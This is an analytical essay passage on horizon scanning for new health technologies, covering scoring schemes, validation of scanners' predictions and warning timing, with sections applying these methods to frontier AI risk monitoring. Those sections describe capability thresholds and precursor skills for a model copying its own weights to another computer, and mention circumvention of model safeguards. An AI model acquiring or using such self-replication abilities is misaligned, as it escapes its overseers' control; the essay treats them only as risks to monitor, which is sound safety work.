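Two experts with conflicts of interest can still move an average score. Suppose three neutral experts give a product 2 and two of the developer's consultants give it 4. The mean rises from 2 to 2.8, but the median stays at 2. Using the median protects against a biased minority, but a single expert who had noticed something important wouldn't change it either.

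### When to score again and when to stop

Expert comments counted for 12 to 15 months. ECRI could also send a topic out again sooner if something happened that might change the experts' minds:

- new trial results that were stronger than the old ones or contradicted them
- a safety alert
- a decision by the American regulator
- trouble after launch, such as slow uptake or insurers who would not pay

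When such news arrived, topics that already had comments went to the front of the queue, ahead of new topics. If nine months passed with no news about a profiled topic, the staff searched for some. A lack of news could mean that a trial was still running or that the company had given up without announcing it.

In 2014, AHRQ asked for rough cost estimates for 55 topics with moderate or high potential for impact. Two of them were already in doubt. Unexpected phase III results had hurt the prospects of a device for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, and the maker of a device to protect the kidneys during scans had run into financial trouble.

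ECRI archived a topic if its trials failed, its developer ran out of money, or the experts saw no potential in it. It also archived topics that had succeeded. It no longer considered a product new two years after approval, or once similar products were in general use, even if the product itself was still in development. ECRI kept the old files because a shelved technology can come back and an earlier failure helps people judge the next product of the same kind.

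### Schemes that add up the points

Some agencies calculate a total and rank by it. In Spain, the Galician agency avalia-t developed a web tool called PriTec with which users can compare up to 50 technologies. Sergas' *Prioritisation of New Health Technologies for Post-Introduction Observation* lists its 14 criteria, which users score from 1 to 9. The criteria fall into four weighted domains:

| Domain | Weight | Criteria |
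|---|---|---|
| Population and users | 35% | Frequency of use, disease burden, impact on users, vulnerable groups |
| Technology | 20% | Innovation, invasiveness, possible use beyond the approved purpose |
| Safety | 25% | Known or expected adverse effects, undetected adverse effects, risks to staff or the environment |
| Organisation and costs | 20% | Training, financial impact, organisational change, ethical, social or legal effects |

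Varela Lema, Ruano Raviña and colleagues (2010) report that a panel of 14 decision makers, 11 clinicians and 8 users (such as members of patients' associations) chose and weighted the criteria. The panel considered 15 criteria and dropped the one with a median score of only 6.

The people who set the weights may not foresee all their effects. For example, if the criteria count equally within each domain, financial impact can add at most five points out of a hundred, even for a drug as expensive as sofosbuvir.

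avalia-t originally designed PriTec to choose technologies already in use that needed further observation. The agency later adapted it to help choose which technologies the Spanish network should assess before the health service decides whether to cover them (avalia-t, 2017). An agency scanning for products three years from launch would need to adapt it again, because nobody yet knows how most of those products will work in ordinary hospitals.

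Weights also depend on who sets them. *Design of a multiple criteria decision analysis framework* reports how health professionals and members of the public weighted criteria for a regional health service. The professionals answered more consistently, and the final weights counted both groups equally. The Scottish Government's *Prevention toolkit* recommends that the people who set the weights not do the scoring. Otherwise someone who favors a particular drug can give more weight to the criteria on which it does well.

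EuroScan, the international network, never settled on one scheme for all its members. *A toolkit for the identification and assessment of new and emerging health technologies* (Simpson, 2014) presents several approaches for agencies to choose from. But *Information service on new and emerging health technologies* (Wild, Simpson and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple scoring scheme, based on EuroScan's criteria, that members tried out to pick technologies for a European newsletter. They started with 104 technologies for one trial issue and 73 for another, and an issue had room for at most twelve.

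Six experienced scanners independently answered five questions about each technology:

- Is it an innovative therapy for a condition with no satisfactory treatment?
- Could it bring a significant health benefit?
- Might it spread too fast or too slowly, or be open to wrong use?
- Could it have a significant effect on costs?
- Would it require major reorganisation, equipment or training?

Each answer earned up to two points. An average total of 0 to 3 marked a technology as potentially low-impact, 4 to 6 as potentially important, and 7 to 10 as potentially highly significant. The scanners also gave a separate opinion on whether the technology belonged in the newsletter and how much space it deserved. An editorial board reviewed the results.

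In this scheme "unknown" earned no points, the same as "minor". A technology with a major health benefit and four unknowns would get 2 points and land in the lowest band. A technology that isn't innovative but has four moderate effects would get 4 and count as potentially important. This is a poor rule for a warning system, which exists largely to deal with things nobody understands yet, though it may be acceptable for a newsletter.

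PriTec treats missing evidence in the opposite way, raising the score for undetected adverse effects if the trials were too small or too short to reveal rare harms. Orlovic (2017), in *Background Paper for Prioritization exercise on Health Technology Assessment*, gives a reason to prefer this. When everyone already agrees that a treatment is worth its price, there is little to gain from assessing it, however many people it helps. Assessing a less valuable treatment with uncertain effects can be better, because the result might change what the health service does.

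### Two kidney treatments

A weighted total can rank two technologies differently than a careful reading of the comments would. Suppose five experts use PriTec's scale and weights to compare orvanexine with an invented dialysis machine that patients use at home while they sleep. The table shows their average scores. A higher safety score means more reason for concern.

| Domain | Weight | Orvanexine | Dialysis machine |
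|---|---|---|---|
| Population and users | 35% | 8 | 5 |
| Technology | 20% | 6 | 5 |
| Safety | 25% | 4 | 5 |
| Organisation and costs | 20% | 4 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Orvanexine ranks first by total score. The comments on it are all much alike: it would help many people, its side effects look familiar, and clinics already give similar injections.

Four of the experts gave the machine a 4 for safety concern, because nobody came to harm in a trial with 60 patients. The fifth, a dialysis nurse, gave it a 9. She wrote that if the needle slips out during the night, the alarm may not go off, and a sleeping patient could bleed to death. She added that the trial could not have revealed this problem because hospital staff checked on the patients every hour.

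An analyst who reads this will rank the machine first, because someone should ask its maker about the alarm this week. Orvanexine is years from launch, and nothing about it is unexpected.

The nurse's warning barely changes the total. If she had given a 4 like everyone else, the average safety score would have been 4 instead of 5, and the machine's total would have been 4.95 instead of 5.2. The median would not have reflected her warning at all, since the median of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 is 4. Five mildly worried experts who each gave a 5 would have produced the same average as four who saw no problem and one who saw a fatal one.

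Reading comments gives a lot of power to the analyst and to whichever expert writes most vividly, and an outsider cannot easily check the result. Wild and colleagues wanted explicit criteria, a checklist and a written record because selection by agreement can be subjective. A reasonable compromise is to use the scores to decide what to read first, and to have the analyst record the reason whenever the final order differs from the scores.

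### What a total assumes

Scores such as "small", "moderate" and "large" are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Adding them assumes that every step is the same size. Suppose one technology scores 4 ("large") and 1 on two criteria, and another scores 3 on both. The second wins by 6 to 5. But if a "large" effect is really worth ten points instead of four, the first wins by 11 to 6, even though the experts' judgements are the same.

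Adding up the scores also assumes that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. This is often sensible; for example, a hospital may accept extra training costs for a better treatment. It makes less sense when one criterion is the risk of death, and a scheme can have a separate rule for such cases.

A third problem is that criteria can overlap. On AHRQ's list, a treatment for a neglected disease would probably score well on both the importance of the need and the overall potential to fulfil it, so adding the two scores would count much the same thing twice. ECRI mostly avoided these problems because its scores did not determine which topics it picked. Only a check against later events can show whether those topics proved important.

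### How AI risks get filtered

Companies that develop frontier AI also have to decide which of a model's abilities deserve attention. They mainly use capability thresholds, which describe in advance the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign contributors, cites frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as examples.

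The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has entry questions much like AHRQ's. The company tracks an ability closely if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities that worry the company but do not meet all of these conditions go into a separate group for further research, similar to "track only". One example is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and survive there.

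The drawback of a single threshold is that a model just short of it may need no extra safeguards, and the next model may be well past it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes marking points on the way to the threshold. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines a precursory capability as a smaller skill that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. To copy itself to another computer, for example, a model has to get access to one, move its own weights there and start running them.

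Apollo proposes sorting such skills into zones, from basic ones to those close to a "red line" that no model should cross. Developers would tell government institutes about each skill when they first found it, and the institutes would handle the information more confidentially the closer the skill was to the red line. Companies' thresholds are currently hard to compare, and Apollo also wants developers to agree on a common list, starting within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

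The zones resemble the phases of a drug trial, but a drug generally goes through its phases in order because regulators require it. An AI model may gain several skills at once, or reach the dangerous ability by a route nobody listed.

These skills are also necessary but not sufficient. If a skill is necessary, every model that can do the dangerous thing will have it, so watching for the skill gives high sensitivity. But many harmless models will have it too. For example, most good coding models can start a program on another computer. Warnings based on one early skill would therefore have a low PPV, and warnings based on several together would have a higher one.

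Governments and companies also rank risks by severity and likelihood. They usually score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Multiplying has the same problem as adding, because a weekly nuisance (1 × 5) gets the same score as a very unlikely catastrophe (5 × 1), even though the two need very different preparations.

The World Internet Conference instead sorts risks by the response they call for:

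| Kind of risk | Response |
|---|---|
| Frequent harm that spreads rapidly | React promptly and contain it |
| Harm that builds up over a long time | Monitor it and adjust early |
| Widespread harm that is difficult to reverse | Test before release, set thresholds in advance, keep the means to shut the system down |
| Other cases | Routine oversight and periodic review |

It identifies misuse and crime, false information and failures in critical systems, where harm has already happened, as the most pressing problems. It also says that nobody understands well enough what might trigger a catastrophe. The newsletter's rule would have placed catastrophes near the bottom of the list as "unknown". The conference lists them in a separate row, with action to be taken before release.

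### Which health criteria carry over

Health agencies change their criteria to suit the people they serve. A Latin American forum described in *Navigating the future* ranked clinical impact first, followed by local needs, effect on budgets and burden of disease. Orlovic, seeking technologies to help older people in poorer countries, added personal autonomy and culture. Of 66 technologies on a Canadian list, 25 were relevant to older people and six made the final selection. A team scanning for AI risks can likewise review the health criteria and keep those that apply.

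Stage of development works well as a criterion for AI too, although the stages differ from those in health technology. An AI ability may exist only in a research paper, in a model that the developer's staff use, in a service open to customers, or in a model that anyone can download, and each stage gives more people access to it.

An early-warning system for AI risk can also score scale of effect, using the number of people harmed instead of the number of patients. AHRQ's score for acceptance doesn't suit AI risk, because a new drug has little effect unless many doctors and patients want it, while a tool for making weapons could be disastrous with one user.

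ECRI archived a product as a "me-too" once similar ones were in general use, but a scanner for AI risk should not stop tracking a model just because an earlier one had the same ability. The second model with a dangerous ability may matter more than the first if the first is closed and anyone can download the second.

An early-warning system for AI risk should replace the criterion of unmet need with gaps in defences, since dangerous abilities don't fill a gap in care. If banks already use a good method to catch a new type of fraud, that fraud is less urgent than one nobody can detect.

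In medicine, a comparator is the existing treatment against which researchers judge a new one. The natural comparator for a new AI model is what people could already do without it, using search engines, textbooks and older software. If each model is compared only with the one before, ten small steps can add up to a large change without any of them looking important. Comparing every model with a baseline from a fixed date avoids this problem, and OpenAI suggests in its framework using the tools available in 2021.

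### A short scoring form for AI

A form for scoring AI signals could have six questions, with each score defined in words so that different scorers mean the same thing by a 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage:** who can use the ability? | Nobody outside a research experiment | The developer's staff | Customers of a service the developer controls | Anyone who downloads it |
| **Novelty:** what does it add to the tools of a fixed earlier year? | Almost nothing | The same, but cheaper or faster | Lets amateurs do what took experts | Something nobody could do |
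| **Scale:** how much harm could one event do? | A few people or one firm | Thousands of people or many firms | A whole region or industry | A country or more |
| **Speed of spread:** how soon could the harm become widespread? | Years | Months | Weeks | Days or less |
| **Reversibility:** can people undo the harm? | Easily | At a high cost | Only in part | No |
| **Defence gap:** what would stop it? | Defences in wide use | Defences that few people use | Defences still in research | Nothing known |

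Scorers could also answer "don't know", which would never count as a low score. Every answer would need a written reason, as in AHRQ's system, and the form would have no total score.

Speed and reversibility get separate scores because they call for different action. Suppose a scanner is looking at two signals. One is a cheap service that imitates voices, which criminals use to pose as relatives or officials. The other is a biology model that could help design a dangerous virus, and its developer plans to release the weights next month. A scorer might answer like this:

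| | Voice service | Biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 3 | 2 |
| Novelty | 3 | 3 |
| Scale | 2 | 4 |
| Speed of spread | 4 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 4 |
| Defence gap | 2 | Don't know |

Adding these scores up, with "don't know" counted as zero, would put the voice service ahead by 16 to 15. The separate scores are more useful. The fraud is already spreading, so banks and the police need to hear about it quickly, but they can block payments, compensate victims and shut the service down. The biology model has harmed nobody so far, but the developer cannot take it back after next month, which makes it the more urgent of the two. Someone can also use the coming weeks to resolve the "don't know" by finding out whether existing screening would catch an order for the virus's DNA.

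If even one scorer gives a signal a 4 for scale or reversibility, with a sensible reason, that should be enough to put it on the agenda of the next meeting. This rule is meant to protect the equivalent of the dialysis nurse. One alarmist could use it to fill every meeting, but the written reasons help because a team can dismiss a weak one in a minute or two. Putting a signal on the agenda is also much less serious than issuing a public warning, which should have a higher threshold.

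AHRQ's rule on conflicts of interest is harder to copy. Nearly all the people who know most about a closed model work for its developer, and many outside experts have worked for a rival, hold shares or take research money from the industry. Some have staked their reputations on AI being dangerous or harmless, which ECRI would have counted as an intellectual conflict. If only two panel members could have conflicts, the rest might never have used the model.

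One way around this is to separate facts from scores. The developer's staff would help write the profile and answer questions about it, but at most two of them would be scorers. Each score would list the scorer's interests, so a reader could see whether only the developer's staff thought the harm was reversible.

Scores for AI should also expire sooner than AHRQ's 12 to 15 months, because several new generations of models can appear in that time. Three months would be a sensible start. Some events should prompt immediate rescoring, such as the release of a model's weights, a steep drop in price, a new way around its safeguards, or a real case of harm.

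Nobody has tried this form. Before relying on it, an agency could give the same 30 old signals to two separate panels and compare their answers. If the panels often disagreed on a question, the agency would need to rewrite the descriptions for that question in the table.

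## Checking past predictions against what happened

Expert scores are predictions, and scanning agencies rarely go back a few years later to check whether they were right. *Horizon scanning for pharmaceuticals* (Lepage-Nefkens, Douw and colleagues, 2017) compared eight public systems in Europe and the United States and found very little data on how well any of them performed.

Only the English centre had a regular audit. Its auditors checked a random selection of briefings for, among other things, a complete search record and a clear statement of what was new about the technology. An agency could pass such an audit and still be wrong about which drugs mattered. In the Netherlands, an outside firm had asked stakeholders what they thought of the scheme that the scanning served, but nobody had formally assessed the scanning itself or planned to.

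A few researchers have compared predictions with later events or judgements. The first to put numbers on it studied the English centre.

### Seven technologies that mattered

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) treated the centre's predictions of which technologies would have a significant impact like the results of a diagnostic test. It compared them with a reference standard, which was expert opinion of each technology's impact three to five years later. The 95 percent interval in the table is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

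| | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 36 to 92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64 to 80% |
| PPV | 14% | 6 to 30% |
| NPV | 98% | 92 to 99% |

The interval for sensitivity is so wide that the centre might have been catching nearly everything important or only about a third of it. The next table shows why, using counts reconstructed from the published percentages and intervals. The real counts may differ slightly.

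| | Proved important | Did not prove important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be important | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Not predicted to be important | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

Five out of seven and ten out of fourteen are both 71 percent, but the published interval fits seven important technologies. Fourteen would have given a narrower interval, from about 45 to 88 percent.

The sensitivity is based on only seven cases, so it would have been 86 percent if the centre had caught one more and 57 percent if it had caught one fewer. The specificity is much more certain because it is based on 115 technologies.

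A standard formula gives the number of important technologies that a study needs:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 71 percent and a margin of ten percentage points either way, n is 79. Important technologies are rare, so finding about 80 of them means following up many more that turn out not to matter.

| Important technologies in the study | 95% interval around a sensitivity of about 70% | Technologies to follow up, at the same base rate |
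|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36 to 92% | about 120 |
| 20 | 48 to 85% | about 350 |
| 80 | 61 to 80% | about 1,400 |

A large agency like the English centre comes across that many in a year or two. But someone would have to find out what became of each one, and few agencies have a budget for that.

The centre probably did better than chance. If it had picked 36 of the 122 technologies at random, it would have caught five or more of the important ones only about 2 percent of the time. Of the technologies it flagged, 14 percent proved important, compared with 2 percent of those it did not flag. The flags were useful even though six out of seven of them were for technologies that did not prove important.

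A centre that never flagged anything would have had a negative predictive value (NPV) of 94 percent, so the study's 98 percent is less impressive than it sounds.

Simpson and colleagues call the accuracy acceptable. This seems fair for a centre that writes short briefings, since it would write roughly seven for each technology that mattered. Warnings that lead to a more expensive response would need a higher positive predictive value.

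### When NICE decides what counts

Packer, Fung and Stevens studied the same centre on a larger scale in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity in the United Kingdom* (2012). They counted a topic as important if NICE selected it. NICE selected 295 of the 752 topics that the centre reported, a PPV of 39 percent. With this many topics, the margin of error is only three or four points. They also counted 21 misses in 268 topics, which implies a sensitivity a little above 90 percent.

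The paper's "false positive rate" of 60 percent is the share of reported topics that NICE did not take up, or one minus the PPV. In medical testing, the term normally means the share of unimportant things that the test flagged, or one minus the specificity. The two figures can differ widely. In the reconstructed table from 2004, 31 of the 36 flagged technologies (86 percent) were false alarms, but the centre had flagged only 31 of the 115 unimportant technologies (27 percent). Anyone comparing two scanners needs to know which figure each one uses.

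We can't tell whether the rise in the centre's PPV from 14 percent to 39 percent reflects an improvement, because the reference standard changed. Experts who look back after several years can see what a technology did, whereas NICE chooses which topics to appraise around the time of launch, partly according to its own remit and workload. A drug that NICE appraised and then rejected would count as a hit, even if hardly anyone in England ever took it. If NICE had enough staff for only 30 topics a year, the centre's PPV would fall whenever the centre reported more topics, however good the extra ones were.

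Using NICE's choices as the benchmark also overstates the centre's sensitivity, because NICE gets many of its topics from the centre. Suppose that 100 technologies deserve NICE's attention and the centre reports 80 of them. NICE hears about five of the other 20 from somebody else and takes up all 85. A researcher who uses NICE's list will find five misses out of 85 and calculate a sensitivity of 94 percent. The true figure is 80 percent, because the centre also missed 15 technologies that aren't on NICE's list.

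A fairer list would come from records that the scanning centre does not influence. For example, researchers could start with the new drugs the NHS spent the most on, or the procedures that spread fastest according to hospital records, and check which of them the centre had flagged. This would leave out technologies that mattered for other reasons, such as safety, but the centre could not hide a miss by failing to mention it.

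Companies' decisions also affect the results. Many topics in the study by Khan and colleagues stalled because the company withdrew the product, and each would count as a false alarm in a simple tally. But a warning about a promising drug may have been reasonable when the centre issued it, so a validation study should count withdrawn products separately.

### Checks in Denmark, Spain and Singapore

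In *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation*, Douw and Vondeling (2007) examined whether Danish cancer specialists could predict which new cancer drugs would affect the country's health service. Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues, including Douw, report that the specialists identified five of the eight drugs that had an impact, a sensitivity of 63 percent (confidence interval about 31 to 86 percent).

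Their summary also lists 19 drugs as correctly dismissed by the specialists, but 19 is more likely the size of the whole sample. If so, the specialists had five hits, three misses, eleven correct dismissals and no false alarms. That looks far better than the English centre's 31 false alarms, but most of the gap may come from the choice of drugs. The five hits and three misses give a base rate of 42 percent (8 of 19), compared with 6 percent in the English study. At a base rate of 42 percent, the English centre's sensitivity and specificity would have given it a PPV of about 66 percent.

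Spain's national network identified 338 emerging non-drug technologies from 2016 to 2023. About two-thirds came from the biomedical press, PubMed or industry. In a preliminary analysis of technologies from these three sources, 31 percent later had a full HTA report, in every case three years after the network identified them.

The 31 percent is a positive predictive value (PPV), with a full report as the reference standard. It may well rise, because if a report usually takes three years, most of the technologies identified after 2020 could not have received one by the end of 2023. To calculate sensitivity, the network would also have to count the full reports on technologies that its scan had missed. Even then, the scan and the reports would not be independent, because the same network produces both.

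Singapore's agency checked its scanning against another agency's list. *Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,703 medical technologies that the agency had identified from 2020 to 2023, and compared those that had received an in-depth assessment with the top ten trends that Canada's HTA agency had named in 2022. This kind of comparison takes little time or money, and it can reveal a subject that the agency has overlooked. But two agencies that read the same trade press will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

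### The American evaluation measured agreement

ECRI's contract for the AHRQ system required an evaluation. Healthcare IT News' *Government to identify new technologies targeting 14 health conditions* quotes ECRI's chief executive saying the organisation was "contractually committed to an independent look back at the accuracy of our work." Mathematica, a research company and ECRI's subcontractor, did the evaluation. Its *Evaluation of the AHRQ Healthcare Horizon Scanning System* describes ECRI as a partner in designing and conducting the study.

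Under the plan that AHRQ (2014) submitted for approval, Mathematica would interview 23 people who worked on the system and invite 700 outsiders, such as insurers, doctors' groups and manufacturers, to rate how useful the system's reports were. It would also look for products that the system should have identified sooner. To judge accuracy, it would survey 67 experts from ECRI's own pool of outside experts, up to five in each medical area, leaving out the two who had commented on the report in question. The plan did not include confidence intervals because the sample was so small.

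The experts would read one of the system's reports and then give their own opinion of how much impact a set of products could have. AHRQ (2015) defines sensitivity as whether the experts agreed that the products ECRI had called potentially high-impact deserved the label, and specificity as whether they agreed that ECRI was right to leave the others out.

AHRQ defines both terms unusually. Its sensitivity starts from the flagged products instead of the important ones, so it is closer to a positive predictive value, and its specificity is closer to a negative predictive value. More importantly, neither measure involves later outcomes. The experts were judging potential, as ECRI's experts had, and many of the products had not yet reached the market.

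*Evaluation of the AHRQ Healthcare Horizon Scanning System*, by Duda, Fleming and colleagues, reported the findings in 2016. Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues summarize them as showing that the assessment of potential impact was reliable and useful. With this design, "reliable" can mean only that similar experts, after reading ECRI's report, tended to agree with ECRI. Agreement matters because a system whose experts disagree at random can't be accurate. But experts can share a mistaken enthusiasm, and this kind of survey would not reveal it.

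In five years the system reviewed 22,500 leads and tracked 2,400 topics. It published lists of potentially high-impact products, and its analysts recorded why they discarded each rejected lead. More than ten years have passed since the last of those reports, so a proper check is now possible. A researcher could take the published lists, add a random sample of discarded leads, and find out which products American hospitals and patients use. As DeLurio and colleagues point out, the system was not designed to predict use or cost, so the researcher would first have to decide what "high impact" should have meant.

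### When the reference standard is wrong

The experts who looked back in the 2004 study may have been wrong about some technologies. Simpson and colleagues call the experts' judgments an imperfect standard and warn that they could bias the results in different ways, depending on the kind of mistake.

Suppose the reconstructed table is correct, but the experts had also mistakenly labelled six of the 115 unimportant technologies as important. If the mistakes were random, the centre would have flagged about two of the six. It would then appear to have seven hits and six misses, instead of five hits and two misses. Its measured sensitivity would fall from 71 to 54 percent, though its predictions had not changed. Mislabelling only 5 percent of the unimportant technologies has such a large effect because only seven technologies were important.

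Now suppose the mistakes were not random. Some of the experts remember the centre's briefings, which leads them to overrate the importance of five flagged technologies. The centre now has ten hits and two misses, a sensitivity of 83 percent, and its PPV doubles from 14 to 28 percent.

The second kind of mistake is more worrying, because it makes the scanner look better and nobody has a reason to complain. It is also more likely when the evaluators know the scanner well. All five researchers in the 2004 study worked at the University of Birmingham, which ran the centre. Packer, who took part in both English studies, had been at the centre since its early years. There is no sign that they favoured it, and a PPV of 14 percent does not make it look good. Without insiders there might have been no studies, since few outsiders have the records or the interest.

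Insiders can still keep the records and let people who didn't work on the original predictions do the judging. The judges would get a mixed list of flagged and unflagged technologies without knowing which were flagged. Two judges could mark each technology separately, which would also show how consistent the reference standard is. If they disagree about one technology in five, a sensitivity of 71 percent should be treated as a rough estimate.

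### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Another difficulty, which Simpson and colleagues raise, is that a warning can look like a mistake because it worked. Early warning systems exist largely to help health services control how new technologies spread, so a successful warning may reduce the technology's impact. Better judges would not solve this problem.

Suppose that ten technologies would each have disrupted the health service if nobody had prepared. The scanner flags eight of them. The health ministry acts on four of the warnings, for example by negotiating a lower price or limiting a treatment to the patients who benefit, and these four cause no disruption. A researcher who later checks the predictions finds six disruptive technologies, four of which the scanner had flagged. The scanner's measured sensitivity is 67 percent, but it would have been 80 percent if the ministry had ignored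 every warning. The four technologies that the ministry acted on also count as extra false alarms.

The opposite can also happen. A briefing may make doctors eager to try a drug they would otherwise have ignored, and its prediction of wide use then comes true partly because of the briefing itself.

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording what people did after each warning and reporting the warnings that led to action separately from those that did not. Warnings that led to no action give a cleaner test, although they may be weaker, because officials probably act on the most convincing ones. Researchers can also compare places. If one country limits a drug after a warning and a similar country does nothing, outcomes in the second country give some idea of what the first one avoided.

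It also helps to break a warning into steps. Before a drug's launch, a health ministry can do little to change whether it will get a licence, cost more than £50,000 a year and suit 10,000 patients. Whether the drug will exceed the budget depends heavily on what the ministry does next. If the warning prompts the ministry to act, a scanner can be right about the licence, price and patient numbers but wrong about the budget.

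### What scans leave out of their reports

To check a prediction, a researcher needs to know exactly what the scanner predicted, when, and what else the scanner considered at the time. Scanning reports often omit this information. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, 2026) presents the first checklist of what a health scanning report should contain. A working group at England's Innovation Observatory tested the checklist by scoring 17 of the observatory's own reports from 2017 to 2024.

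| Item | Reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 100% |
| Rules for what to include | 100% |
| Sources searched | 94% |
| How the scanners selected signals | 46% |
| Full search strategy | 38% |
| List of technologies considered but excluded | 9% |
| Missing data and how the authors dealt with it | 0% |
| Registration or a protocol written in advance | 0% |

The reports were clear about what the scanners were looking for but much less clear about how they chose. The 9 percent figure matters most for validation because, without a list of exclusions, a researcher can calculate positive predictive value from the published report but not sensitivity.

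Some of the gaps have explanations. An early scan of patents and laboratory work has little data to report. Customers sometimes insist on confidentiality, which can rule out a public protocol. The figures also cover only what the observatory published, and its internal files may contain more. Seventeen reports from one agency are a small sample. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral plans to test the checklist with outside experts.

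The current checklist would not fix the problem. Of its 35 items, 28 are mandatory, but the list of excluded technologies is one of the seven optional ones. The checklist has no item for a prediction that someone could later mark right or wrong, or for a date on which to check it. A scanner could complete every item and still leave a future researcher unsure what it had predicted. Adding such a prediction and a date to a report would take an hour or two.

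### What could settle a warning about AI?

A health researcher can find out whether a drug was licensed, how many patients took it and what it cost. Warnings about AI can be harder to check because they may concern a crime that victims never report or an ability that a developer doesn't disclose. There are also several possible reference standards, and evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same warning depending on which one they use.

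Suppose a monitoring group warns in January that cheap voice imitation will within a year get past the voice checks some banks use to identify customers by phone. In March the banks read the warning, and most stop relying on the checks. In December the group wants to know whether its prediction was right.

Suppose a monitor predicted widespread harm from voice fraud at banks, and a later count finds two confirmed thefts, both small. That suggests a false alarm, but the number of thefts depends on the banks' defences as well as the threat, and the banks changed their defences because of the warning. The count will also miss some thefts, because a bank may record a voice fraud as a stolen password. Still, the monitor should have to explain why the widespread harm it predicted did not occur.

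Near misses are attacks that failed or dangers that somebody noticed in time. Suppose a monitor warned that imitated voices would get past banks' identity checks, and the banks' records later show 400 calls in which one did, but an employee became suspicious for another reason. Those calls suggest that the warning was right. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so they provide a larger sample, and many still happen when people respond well to the warning. But the banks have to keep records and share them, and the monitor has to define a near miss in advance, or else any odd telephone call may count as one.

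A later test can answer the narrower question of whether the predicted ability was real. Researchers could set up the voice check as it worked in January and try to fool it with the tools that criminals can buy in December. If they succeed nine times out of ten, the ability was real, whatever the banks did in the meantime. Horizon scanners in health have no quite equivalent test, because they can't go back and run a health service without the warning. AI researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it again years later with better tools. To retest a closed model, they need the developer's help, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

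A successful test does not show that anyone would have committed the crime, however, because criminals may have easier ways to steal.

An expert panel can consider all of this evidence together and judge warnings for which no good count exists, which is why Simpson and colleagues used expert opinion. For AI, some panel members will already have commented on the original warning. Hiding the sources of the warnings would help a little, though experts in a small field can often guess who wrote them.

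The group should therefore use tests to judge claims about what a model can do, and incidents and near misses to judge claims about harm. The panel can judge whatever remains. The voice warning would get one mark for the ability, which the group predicted correctly, and another for the harm, with a note that most banks had acted. Whoever issues a warning should say at the time how it will be judged, because if the group could choose the standard in December, it would be tempted to choose the 400 near misses.

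### How an AI monitor could mark its own work

Many publications about AI risk contain little that anyone could check against what happened. Reports of test results usually make no predictions, and a statement that a risk is "growing" or "could become serious" can hardly be checked, because almost any later event would fit it.

Tests for dangerous abilities do, however, supply many predictions that can be checked. When a developer finds that a model falls short of the threshold for a dangerous ability and releases it, the developer is in effect predicting that people will not get the model to do the dangerous thing. Outsiders then spend months trying different tools and techniques on it. A monitor could check each negative finding after a year to see whether anyone had proved it wrong. This would fill in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, which health scanners usually leave empty. It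 would also show how often testers had underestimated a model, which critics of such testing often suspect but seldom measure.

A monitor may not be able to check every signal that it considered but did not flag, so it can check a random sample instead. Suppose a monitor considered 1,000 signals and flagged 100, of which 60 proved important. It then checks a random 90 of the 900 it did not flag and finds that two proved important. Because it checked one in ten, it probably missed about 20 in total. It therefore flagged an estimated 60 of 80 important signals, a sensitivity of 75 percent.

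This estimate is rough, because finding two misses in a sample of 90 is compatible with anything from about 5 to 70 misses in total. The true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 46 to 92 percent. But the monitor would have checked only 190 signals instead of 1,000, and it could sample more if it needed a more precise estimate. It must not follow up only the unflagged signals that later made the news, because nearly all of these are misses and cannot show how many signals it was right to leave unflagged.

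A scorecard would need a short entry for every warning, written on the day the monitor issues it:

- what the monitor expects to happen, in words that a stranger could check
- the date by which it should happen
- how likely the monitor thinks it is
- which reference standard will settle it, and who will do the marking
- what anyone did in response, added later

The last item accounts for self-defeating warnings. Recording the likelihood makes it possible to check whether events the monitor called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. The monitor would need only one line for each signal it rejected, including the reason.

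Whoever grades a monitor's past predictions should be independent of both the monitor and the developers it watches. This is hard to arrange because so many of the experts have ties to the industry. Two monitors could grade each other's warnings at little cost, though they may be lenient if each expects leniency in return. A university group with no role in either monitor would be better, if someone paid for it.

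The number of cases will limit what any scorecard can prove. AI changes fast enough that a monitor might collect 80 important developments within a few years if it counts fairly ordinary ones, such as a new type of fraud or a new way around a model's safeguards. That would be enough to measure its sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. But a catastrophe that has never happened provides no cases, and catching 60 of 80 new frauds shows only that a monitor is good at noticing frauds. Its record on the smaller steps that would have to precede a catastrophe would be more relevant, and evaluators can already test for some of those.

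## How early a warning can come

Once scanners judge a development important, they have to decide when to warn people about it. An earlier warning leaves more time to prepare but rests on less evidence. England's scanning centre aimed to report new drugs about 20 months before launch and new uses of existing drugs about 15 months before, according to *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016). To time these reports, it asked the drug companies for their expected launch dates.

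### Companies' dates for their own drugs

The companies' predicted dates were usually wrong. European regulators licensed 194 new drugs and new uses between 2009 and 2013, and the centre's confidential records held a company's predictions for 123 of them. Doos and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it named the right month or the month on either side.

By this standard, companies correctly predicted 44 percent of the dates on which they would apply for a licence, but only 24 percent of the dates on which they would receive one. Of the 80 drugs with both predictions on record, nine had both right. A company has some control over when it applies, but the regulator decides when to grant the licence and may ask for more information first.

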